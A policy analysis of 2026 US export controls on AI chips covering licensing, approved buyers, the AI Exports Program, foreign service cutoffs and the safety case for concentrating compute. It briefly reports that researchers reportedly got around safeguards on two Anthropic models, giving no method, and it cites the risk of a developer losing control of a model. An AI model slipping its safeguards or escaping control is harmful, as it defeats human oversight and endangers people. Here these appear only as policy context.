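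Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will review applications case by case, a less severe policy than the one on ownership. A Chinese company that wants to buy chips for its own data centre in Kuala Lumpur faces a presumption of denial, while a Malaysian company that wants to rent the same chips to that company does not. The bureau presents the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable, and companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have an interest in contesting them.

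The Diffusion Rule limited computing power in Tier 2 mainly by country. The data-centre licence depends instead on who the customer is, and it applies in Germany and Japan as well as in Malaysia. On its own, it would have replaced most of the old ranking of countries with a single division between D:5 companies and everyone else.

### The five named countries

The same rule, however, put Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in a new group. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, whoever the data centre's customers are, because the bureau considers that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files regular reports.

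The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the group after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Under the Diffusion Rule, moving a country to another tier would have meant changing a published list with quotas attached. The new power is quicker to use, and its criterion, a risk of diversion, is broad enough to cover almost any country with a growing data-centre industry and Chinese customers. A government outside the group cannot easily tell how close it is to being added.

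The rule also affects chip design in the five countries. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the bureau has reduced the ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. American officials may therefore decide whether a Malaysian or Brazilian company can receive a processor that it designed itself and had made in Taiwan. For the third meaning of concentration, the ability to build frontier AI, this may matter more over time than the licence for Nvidia's chips, because it also affects companies that design their own chips as an alternative to Nvidia's.

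The bureau also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. Import restrictions stand out because they would let Washington punish lax policing of chips by limiting a country's sales of unrelated goods. The United States has not yet used any of these measures against a state under the new rule, and the bureau's summary does not define how much evasion a government must tolerate before it faces them.

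### The end of the Diffusion Rule and the ranking that remains

The November rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the worldwide licence requirement, its exceptions and the control on model weights. An Indian developer that trains a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations no longer has to consider an American licence requirement specific to such weights.

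When the worldwide requirement was removed, the older requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 took legal effect again, and the five named countries were added to those groups. The table compares the two systems for non-American buyers with no parent company in a D:5 country.

| Destination | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan | No limit for companies from Tier 1 | No licence |
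| Poland, India | National allocation | No licence |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | National allocation | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | National allocation | Licence, with large purchases under individual agreements |
| China | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review up to H200 class |

Countries are still ranked, but the middle group has changed. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted Poland and Malaysia equally, but Poland can now buy as freely as Germany, while Malaysia needs permission. Far fewer countries face restrictions than the 120 or so in Tier 2. For those that do, the outcome is harder to predict, because officials judge each licence application individually, whereas the allocation gave buyers a known quantity to plan around.

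### Changes since 19 November

On 23 November the bureau filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the bureau cited a "significant risk" that they would be or become involved in diverting chips, but did not claim that a diversion had occurred. The seven companies now need a licence for any item under US export rules, with a presumption of denial.

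A week later Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Congress may soon limit what the president can grant by licence. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September, but the decisive support came from Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December he backed adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, his first signal of support according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed. Congress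 has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, though they had not as of 5 December.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access from China and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The ban would stop a president from offering Blackwells to Beijing in a trade negotiation the way Trump offered H200s.

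The MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make chips, would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. The Netherlands and Japan, both in the old Tier 1, would keep unlimited access to chips but lose some of their freedom to decide what their own companies may sell.

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. This requirement would cover chips sent to Germany as well as Malaysia, whereas the licence applies only to the five named countries.

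## Approved buyers and the position of US cloud companies

Each export licence covers one buyer and one order, but a large data centre needs many orders of chips over several years. The United States has therefore let some companies qualify in advance as validated end users, whose suppliers can ship without applying for a licence each time. Approval also gives a company power over local firms, universities and ministries. If its competitors have to wait for licences, these customers will tend to rent from the company that already has chips, which can decide whom to serve within the conditions the US government sets.

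### The data-centre programme of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security had long run a validated end user programme for selected companies in China and India. On 2 October 2024 it opened a version for data centres to cultivate "trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips (Federal Register, 2024). A company could apply for a site in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5. Eligible countries then included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

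Applicants had to give American officials a list of their current and potential customers and of any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. They also had to describe the physical security of each site, the rules for staff access, their plans for handling security breaches, and how much computing power each intended use would need. They had to show that no prohibited supplier's equipment would enter the data centre, and their own government had to assure Washington that the chips would be safe and secure.

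Once approved, a company had to report every six months on its stock of chips, how it used them and who its customers were, and it had to admit American officials for on-site reviews. The bureau could also cap the computing power the company supplied to countries or organisations of concern. Two years later, the November 2026 rule imposed a similar limit on data centres everywhere.

In return, suppliers could send the company chips and most other controlled equipment that a data centre needs without a licence for each shipment. They still had to obtain a certificate from the company and notify it of what they were shipping. The chips had to stay at the company's own approved sites, but the rule set no limit on the number of chips. The bureau expected only about ten applications.

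According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee drawn from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce must vote unanimously to approve a company but can remove one by majority vote. A single department can therefore block a company's approval.

### Universal and national status

In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule split the data-centre programme into universal and national status. Universal status was for companies with their headquarters, and any ultimate parent, in Tier 1. One approval would have let such a company build data centres throughout Tiers 1 and 2. National status was for companies based in Tier 2, and each approval would have covered one country.

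National status came with a cap, which CSIS puts at about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 at the end of 2027.

CSIS counts 19 requirements for approval, from secure transport and staff vetting to the disposal of old hardware. The strictest were meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Companies had to limit how fast data could leave their systems and let users reach models only through narrow software interfaces. They also had to notify the authorities when someone trained an advanced model. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, applicants also needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so.

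A company such as Microsoft already had most of the necessary security and compliance systems. Many Tier 2 companies would have had to build them. CSIS also expected officials to examine these companies' links with China more closely, since many had installed Chinese networking equipment to save money. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* advised them to weigh the value of national status against disclosing trade secrets to the US government and losing Chinese business.

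### The placement limits

Universal status had no fixed cap, but it restricted where a company could put its chips. A US company had to keep at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States and at least 75% in Tier 1 as a whole. It could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A company with chips equal to one million H100s would have faced these limits:

| Location | Limit | H100-equivalents |
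|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | 500,000 |
| Tier 1, including the United States | At least 75% | 750,000 |
| All Tier 2 countries together | At most 25% | 250,000 |
| Any one Tier 2 country | At most 7% | 70,000 |

The company would have needed sites in at least four Tier 2 countries to use the whole 250,000. It could have installed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's separate allocation for ordinary buyers. Four American companies of the same size could together have installed 280,000 there.

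The percentages also tied a company's growth abroad to its growth in the United States. Once the company had 70,000 chips in Malaysia, each further chip there would have required about 13 more elsewhere. If it was also at its minimum US share, about seven of those 13 would have had to be in the United States.

A percentage limit allows a large company more chips than a small one. A cloud company with 50,000 chips could have put only 3,500 in Malaysia, too few to attract a major customer. An approved Malaysian company could have had 320,000 in its own country by the end of 2027. An American company could have matched that only if it owned about 4.6 million worldwide. On paper, a local company with national status therefore had the largest allowance in a Tier 2 country, but it was difficult to get that status, and to get it soon enough.

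The limits would have stopped American companies from later shifting much more of their capacity abroad, even if cheap land and electricity drew them there. They would not have forced the industry as a whole to move chips, because the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity and Tier 1 countries together had more than three quarters, according to CSIS, which used SemiAnalysis data.

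### Who would have gained and lost

CSIS describes how a delay in approval could have led a local operator to rent out its data centre to an American company. Developers in Malaysia were building halls for the newest chips, with liquid cooling and very dense power supplies, and developers usually borrow heavily for such projects. An operator waiting for national status would have had loan payments to make and no income from AI customers. An American company with universal status could have installed chips at once, so the operator would probably have leased it the hall. The data centre would still have been in Malaysia, but the American company would have controlled its computing power.

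India had some protection because American cloud companies already accounted for much of its planned capacity. Reliance, the Indian conglomerate, was in a weaker position. It planned a three-gigawatt campus in Gujarat that could hold 2.1 million H100s, at about 700,000 per gigawatt, but even with national status it could have filled only about 15% of the campus by the end of 2027. CSIS expected Australia to gain the most of any Tier 1 country other than the United States, because it had about three gigawatts of planned capacity and several companies that specialise in building data centres for the large American cloud providers.

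Some American companies would have lost too. Oracle, a smaller cloud provider than Microsoft, Amazon or Google, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7% limit. At CSIS's price of about $25,000 per H100, half of that money would buy 130,000 chips, and Oracle would have needed nearly 1.9 million worldwide to keep those within 7% of its total. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, attacked the policy in three increasingly sharp blog posts between December 2024 and February 2025. CSIS attributes the posts to the company's plans in Malaysia. Oracle could have stayed within the limit by building much more in Tier 1 countries, but it would have had to change its strategy and find the money.

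SemiAnalysis alleged favouritism by including the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in the title of its study of the rule. Regulatory capture means that a company or industry has bent a rule to its own interests. The rule did favour the largest cloud companies, which had the most chips in the United States to offset those placed abroad and the most experience with security audits. This does not prove that Microsoft shaped the rule. The government could have chosen the same design to keep frontier training in the United States, and the placement limits also restricted Microsoft.

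The limits would have become much more restrictive as data centres grew. An American company would have needed the equivalent of at least ten million H100s worldwide before it could put a gigawatt of capacity, the size of the first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus, in the Emirates. The Trump administration removed this restriction on American companies, along with the caps on their foreign competitors, when it declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

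### The same purchase by a local and an American company

The November 2026 rule again treats American and local buyers differently, but does not restore the placement limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent from the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster explains that the exemption depends on reports that the party shipping or transferring the chips must file. Validated end users under the 2024 programme had to report on their own customers, so the American operator now has less to do than they did.

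Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American one each want 2,000 Nvidia B200s for a data centre in Johor, southern Malaysia. Each order comes to 72 million TPP, or about 4,600 H100-equivalents.

To supply the Malaysian company, the seller must apply for a licence and identify everyone who will receive the chips. Officials from up to four departments may review the application, and the company cannot be sure whether or when they will approve it. It has to decide whether to build the hall, borrow the money and sign up customers before it knows. If it later orders more chips, the seller will need another licence.

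When the American company buys chips, the seller confirms where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, ships the chips and files the report. The American company can promise its customers a starting date and order 2,000 more chips the following month.

Both companies face the same limit on renting to Chinese customers. If either plans to rent them more than 12 million TPP, one sixth of the new cluster, the chips need the separate data-centre licence. The exemption frees the American company only from the licence that depends on the destination.

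A German company would be in the same position as the Malaysian one, because the new exemption covers only American companies. Under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, universal status was open to companies from all Tier 1 countries.

| Company buying 2,000 B200s for Malaysia | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | National status, or a licence within the national allocation | No licence | Licence |
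| German | Universal status, or a licence within the national allocation | No licence | Licence |
| American | Universal status, or a licence within the national allocation | No licence | No licence, but the seller reports |

The rule has been in force for little more than two weeks, so nobody yet has figures on its effect on competition, but the likely direction is fairly clear. A customer that needs computing power this quarter will prefer a provider that can name a delivery date, and so will a bank deciding which data centre to finance. Delay also makes the chips less valuable. If performance doubles every 1.9 years, as CSIS assumes, an operator that waits six months for a licence will be competing against chips about 20% faster than the ones it ordered.

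Local operators can respond by leasing their halls to American companies or by selling themselves to an American parent, which would bring them under the exemption. Either response would leave the chips in Malaysia or Brazil but move control to the United States. Of the three kinds of concentration, the exemption mainly increases the second, the concentration of ownership and operation in a few companies. The largest American cloud companies are best placed to benefit because they can pay for new data centres without waiting for a lender. But the exemption is also open to small American companies, and it sets no percentage limit on them.

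### Who has approval today

Every company with an American ultimate parent has the American exemption automatically, so there is no application and no list of members. Other companies in the five countries must apply for a licence or seek some form of advance approval, and the status of the approval programmes is uncertain.

The list of validated end users published in the Federal Register in October 2024 included the Chinese subsidiaries of AMD and Applied Materials. They had qualified under the older general programme, for goods and technology used in making and developing chips, so their status was unrelated to AI data centres. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) records that the bureau created customs codes for shipments under universal and national status after the Diffusion Rule. The guidelines for both were still in the regulations in August 2026, but it is unclear whether any company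 ever obtained either status.

Both have probably now ended, since the November rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule's regulatory changes. The 2024 data-centre programme is older and may still be in effect. On its original terms, it would now be open to a Malaysian or Brazilian operator, because it covered every country outside group D:5 where advanced chips need a licence.

The best-known approvals of foreign buyers went to G42 and Humain individually, as part of their governments' agreements with Washington. An ordinary cloud company in Johor or São Paulo cannot get approval this way on its own.

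### Supervision by nationality or by conduct

One argument for approved buyers is that American officials can inspect a few large operators but cannot follow every server sold to thousands of companies in dozens of countries. CSIS found this problem in the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, under which the bureau would have relied on buyers to report how much they had already bought. A company that had used up its allowance could have ordered through another company, and exporters usually cannot see whether a customer passes chips on.

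American operators are even easier to supervise because American courts can reach their executives and much of their property. Officials worry more about local operators because of the suspicions about Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company.

One counterargument is that the government could supervise companies according to their conduct rather than their nationality. Under its 2024 programme, any operator outside the D:5 countries could qualify by accepting inspections and reporting its customers. A Malaysian company that accepted those terms would give officials more information than they get from a seller's reports about an American buyer. An American parent company also doesn't guarantee that a data centre's customers are who they claim to be, because a Chinese company can use an intermediary to rent from an American operator as well as from a Malaysian one.

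Vetting by conduct takes staff. The bureau planned for about ten applicants in 2024, and it might struggle if every sizeable operator in the five countries applied. It could inspect only large clusters and let small buyers order up to a fixed amount, but it would then have to deal with buyers who combine their allowances.

Supervision is a good reason to vet large operators, and the reach of American courts is a reason to treat American companies somewhat differently. Neither explains very well why a German company with first-rate security must wait for a licence when an American company with poor security need not. Commercial policy may explain more of it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology, and exempting American cloud companies helps with that whether or not it prevents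 diversion. A fast route to approval for local and allied operators that accept inspections would remove most of their disadvantage without reducing supervision. Operators in the five countries can ask for one during the public comment period, which is still open.

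## Selling AI services abroad or letting countries own the chips

A country can use AI without owning any chips. A hospital in Brazil can send questions to a model running in Virginia, and a Malaysian bank can rent processors from an American cloud company in Johor. Such services quickly bring many of the benefits of AI, but the outside company that provides them, or the government that regulates it, can end them. How much the export controls harm a country therefore depends partly on which form of access it still has.

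### Five forms of access

| Form | What the user can do | What happens in a dispute | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model over the internet | Use it, build products on it and sometimes adapt it on the developer's servers | The developer can end access at once | The developer's country's, plus local law on the user |
| Rented chips in a cloud data centre, at home or abroad | Run any model whose weights the user holds, adapt it or train a new one | The cloud company can end the rental, but the user can move its own models elsewhere | The cloud company's home country's and the host country's |
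| Chips on local soil run by a US company | The same as with other rented chips, with data kept in the country | The US company can suspend service, and the host state can seize the site | American and local |
| Chips owned and run locally | Run, adapt and train models, and choose whom to serve | The chips keep working, but repairs, updates and new chips may stop | Local, plus US rules on resale and some customers |
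| Downloaded weights | Run and adapt the model on any suitable chips | Nobody can recall the file, but new versions may stop | Local, plus the developer's licence terms |

A data centre on local soil gives the host country only limited protection. A government that seized an American-run site would have the machines, but the operator's engineers, login systems and software updates might all be abroad.

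Owning chips does not make a country independent either. The developers of the best closed models do not let customers download them, so a ministry with its own data centre still has to reach those models over the internet. A country can be confident of keeping a model running through a dispute only if it has both the weights and the chips, which means using an open-weight model. These models usually trail the best closed ones, although GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes several recent Chinese open models as competitive near the frontier.

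### Control, diffusion and leverage

Sam Winter-Levy set out three strategies for American AI exports in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, after Trump's election in November 2024 but before his return to office. The essay draws on dozens of interviews, including some in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh.

Under a strategy of control, the United States and a few allies would keep physical possession of the most advanced chips and model weights. Supporters worry that a host state could steal a model from a data centre on its territory or seize the whole site, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and it would be easier for them to infiltrate a data centre in Saudi Arabia. American companies could still sell access to their models over the internet, since the weights would stay where they are.

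Supporters of diffusion want American companies to sell as much as possible before Chinese suppliers arrive, because customers who have built on one cloud system rarely switch to another. They point to American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow. They also doubt that remote services will satisfy foreign governments for long. Finished models do not always need the newest chips to run, so China could soon offer countries local data centres and more sovereignty than an American cloud provides.

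The third strategy, leverage, makes access conditional. AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe favoured narrow conditions, such as reporting AI incidents, securing model weights and keeping registers of chips. Others would ask for more, including a break with Huawei, support in United Nations votes or access for American forces. But bargaining takes time. Microsoft complained about its long wait for licences to equip its partnership with G42, even after the Emirati company had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese firms. One person in the industry warned Winter-Levy that national quotas would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusted each state. The Diffusion Rule introduced such quotas soon afterwards.

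Much of the disagreement between control and diffusion is about timing. If decisive breakthroughs are a few years away, even a short lead is valuable. If AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, the countries that use it most widely will gain most, whoever invented it. Both could be partly true, because models can improve quickly while hospitals and ministries take years to adopt them. A government that believed this might guard the weights of its best models while selling access to the models everywhere.

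American policy in 2026 combines all three strategies. Limits on sales to China are a form of control, and the Gulf agreements are a form of leverage. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a "dual-track approach" in which Washington tightens access to chips while packaging American technology for sale abroad.

### The American AI Exports Program

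The sales effort began with Executive Order 14320 of July 2025. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* summarises its aims as making the United States the world's supplier of AI, bringing partners into an American-led system and countering Chinese influence.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the terms for groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages. Each package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or farming. An American company must lead each group, and companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, may not join.

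At least 51% of the value of the hardware should come from manufacturing in the United States. That may be hard to achieve while TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, but officials can accept packages that fall short. Americans must also own at least 51% of the company that owns the model, with an exception for open-weight models. A French open-weight model, for example, could qualify if an American company deployed and supported it, but a Chinese one could not.

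In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" may be the main supplier of hardware and cloud services, or provide the model, but only in its own country. Applicants must explain who will build, own and operate the system. The owner does not have to be American, so a package could include a locally owned data centre, although most of the rules favour American suppliers.

The government promotes the chosen packages to foreign buyers. It may refer them for public financing and review their licence applications sooner, but it does not promise to approve the licences. A Malaysian company that bought its own chips through one of these packages would still need permission under the November 2026 rule.

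The programme has moved slowly. The International Trade Administration reported 78 applications in July 2026, and GPPi still considered the programme in its "inception phase" in August. By 17 November the Commerce Department had chosen a first group of 33 packages, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). These are offers that foreign customers still have to buy. The department planned to open a second kind of application on 30 November, for companies pursuing specific opportunities abroad.

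Sales alone would not prove that the programme had changed anything. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals companies would have made anyway. CNAS (2025) advised the government to spend public money mainly in "swing markets", countries that matter strategically but where private companies may invest too little. By that standard, a subsidised data centre in a poorer country would be a better test of the programme's effect than another large project in the Gulf.

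The largest recent agreement was nevertheless in the Gulf, made directly between two governments. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies will run in Qatar. Qatar accepted requirements on security and customer checks. The department links the deal to an economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion that Trump agreed with Qatar in May 2025.

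Qatar's own company, QAI, could receive a third of the chips, compared with the fifth planned for G42 in the Emirates. If the chips were B200s, QAI's share would be 3.6 billion TPP, more than four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all ordinary buyers in a Tier 2 country combined.

### Why a country might prefer services

A data centre costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is busy. Suppose a country buys 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the price CSIS used. If it spreads that cost over four years and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, the chips and electricity cost about $72.5 million a year, excluding networks, buildings and staff. That is 83 cents per chip per hour if every chip runs constantly, or $2.76 per useful hour if the chips are busy only 30% of the time.

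A cloud company can spread its demand across many customers and time zones, so it can usually keep its chips busier than a single government can. It also takes on the risk of the chips becoming outdated. At the rate of improvement CSIS assumes, a new chip at the end of those four years would do more than four times as much work as each chip the country had bought.

Services also give users the best closed models, which a country cannot run on its own chips. A clinic can start using a service within days, without a data centre or specialists to run one. As supporters of diffusion argue, most of the economic benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from its use across many industries, so a poor country may gain more by spending a limited budget on training, internet connections and subscriptions than on processors.

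Some objections to foreign services also have technical solutions. With "confidential computing", special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so the cloud company cannot read it. CNAS (2026) argues that this could let partner governments keep meaningful control while American companies supplied the computing power. The extra cost may be too high for some countries, and CNAS suggests that the exports programme help pay for it in sensitive fields such as health, finance and defence. However, encryption does not prevent the cloud company from ending the service.

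### How often American suppliers have cut off foreign users

American technology companies were withdrawing services from foreign customers before advanced AI arrived, usually because of sanctions. In October 2019 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, said it would deactivate accounts in Venezuela to comply with an American executive order. It reversed the decision within weeks, after the US Treasury granted it a licence. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself.

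Sanctions from outside the United States can also lead an American company to cut off a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later.

These cases involved sanctions on a particular government, person or company, so most customers in friendly countries could reasonably think they were safe. The United States issued a much broader order on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company decided it could comply only by disabling both models for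 everyone, including Americans.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to security researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, and the order followed within about a day. Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its concern, according to *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

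The order lasted 18 days and covered two models, so most customers could presumably switch to an older Claude model or to another developer. But Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the order, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. A hospital or power company that had built its daily operations around one model might have had more trouble.

It is unclear whether the government had the legal power to do this. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis which points out that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server. Legion also argued that Congress had never authorised such an order. But a court ruling against the government months after an 18-day interruption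 would do little to help foreign customers.

The next order could be easier to carry out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With reliable checks, a developer could keep serving Americans while cutting off everyone else. That would be better for American customers, but it would also remove much of the harm a ban does within the United States, and that harm is one of the main reasons for officials to lift a ban quickly.

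Developers also restrict their models without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit such flaws, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. Anthropic had a good reason to limit a model that could help attackers, but a foreign bank or ministry outside the selected group could not use the model to check its own systems, no matter how much money or how many chips it had.

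The US government also worries about depending on an AI developer. In September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court, however, had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals court's ruling did not concern foreign buyers, but they can infer that they face the same risk. India's defence ministry, for example, has less influence over Anthropic than the Pentagon does, and must also consider what the US government might order the company to do.

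### What a country gains from its own chips

The withdrawals so far show that a foreign customer may lose American AI without warning, and that good relations with Washington are not complete protection. They do not suggest that a typical customer will lose access in any given year. A sensible response is for a country to have enough chips of its own to keep essential services running, which takes far fewer than training a leading model.

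Suppose a government wants a fallback for a million public employees. Each processes 200,000 tokens a day, mostly documents for the model to read, and the open-weight model uses 40 billion parameters for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token:

1,000,000 × 200,000 × 2 × 40 billion = 1.6 × 10²² operations a day

An H100 running at 20% of its 8-bit speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the government would need about 470 of them if the work were spread evenly over 24 hours. If everyone worked in the same six hours, it would need about 1,900, which is less than 4% of the Diffusion Rule's national allocation and would cost about $47 million at CSIS's price.

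The estimate is rough and depends heavily on how people use AI. If each employee had agents that processed ten million tokens a day, the government would need more than 23,000 chips, even if the work were spread over the whole day. It could keep the cost down by reserving the fallback for hospitals, emergency services and payments.

A fallback also improves a country's bargaining position. A government that can keep its hospitals running on an open model can refuse a steep price rise or an unwelcome political condition that it might otherwise have to accept. This matters most before the country commits to a supplier. Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion article in favour of the exports programme, argues that a country's choice of AI supplier becomes "nearly impossible to reverse" once the infrastructure is in place. The article offers this as a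 reason for the United States to sell quickly, but it is an equally good reason for a buyer to insist on software that can run several companies' models and to keep copies of its own data.

Local skills are harder to price. Engineers who run a cluster learn to schedule work, repair failures and adapt models to local languages and laws. They can learn some of this on rented chips, so a country doesn't need to own a large data centre to train engineers. Owning one gives the country more freedom to decide who uses the machines, and it could reserve time for universities or young companies that a commercial provider would serve last.

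Sovereign compute still depends on American decisions, because the owner needs new chips every few years and may need a licence to buy them. But a locally owned data centre running an open model would fall behind over several years if Washington refused the next licence, whereas users of Fable 5 lost access to it in an evening.

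## The safety case for keeping frontier computing power in a few states

Some people who worry about catastrophic accidents and attacks would prefer that few countries had enough chips to build frontier AI models, even though a country has good reasons to want its own chips. They have several arguments. If every developer of very powerful AI has some chance of making a catastrophic mistake, such as losing control of a model, then having fewer developers makes such a mistake less likely. A country that is well ahead can delay a model while researchers test it and still keep its lead. Thieves are more likely to copy a model's weights from a data centre with weak security. Hostile governments and terrorist groups cannot misuse a model without getting access to it. A few governments can also negotiate and check a safety agreement more easily than fifty can, although the governments left out may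 have little reason to support it.

The case is strongest for disasters that would cross borders. If a model in one country helped someone design a pathogen, the disease would spread to other countries. People in Brazil therefore have an interest in how many laboratories worldwide could build such a model, even if none is in Brazil. Preventing such a disaster could benefit them more than renting AI from abroad would hurt them.

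Strategic rivalry is a different reason for the same controls. The argument for limiting the number of developers would support a Chinese monopoly on chips as well as an American one, while the argument that the United States must lead would not. Denying dangerous tools to others can serve either safety or rivalry. Almost every government wants to keep such tools from terrorists, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their countries could work together on this. Governments disagree, however, about which states are hostile.

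### The reasons the US government gave

The US government justified the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 by citing both the risk of misuse and the need for American technological leadership. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. A model trained on chemical or biological data, for example, could give untrained people protocols and help them troubleshoot. The bureau also cited the statement in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. In the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the rule would ensure that the infrastructure for frontier training stayed in the United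 States and closely allied countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to the argument about accidents in its public guidance on the caps. It said that setting them three years ahead would give the industry predictability while reducing the risks of "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters. But the rule let companies from Tier 1 countries buy unlimited chips for use anywhere in 19 countries, and it did not limit the number of American developers. Officials who were mainly worried about accidents would have had little reason to give allies so much access.

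*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a RAND paper, describes three goals that seem to compete: keeping the United States and its key partners in the lead, managing security risks, and spreading beneficial technology. The government tried to pursue all three by using compute as leverage over how AI spreads. The goals do conflict. Selling India another 50,000 chips would spread the benefits of AI and win customers for American companies, but it would also give officials more machines to track. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* puts more weight on China. It argues that restricting chips worldwide and then offering exemptions gave the bureau the leverage to make data-centre companies report where their chips and closed models were, and so to close routes to China.

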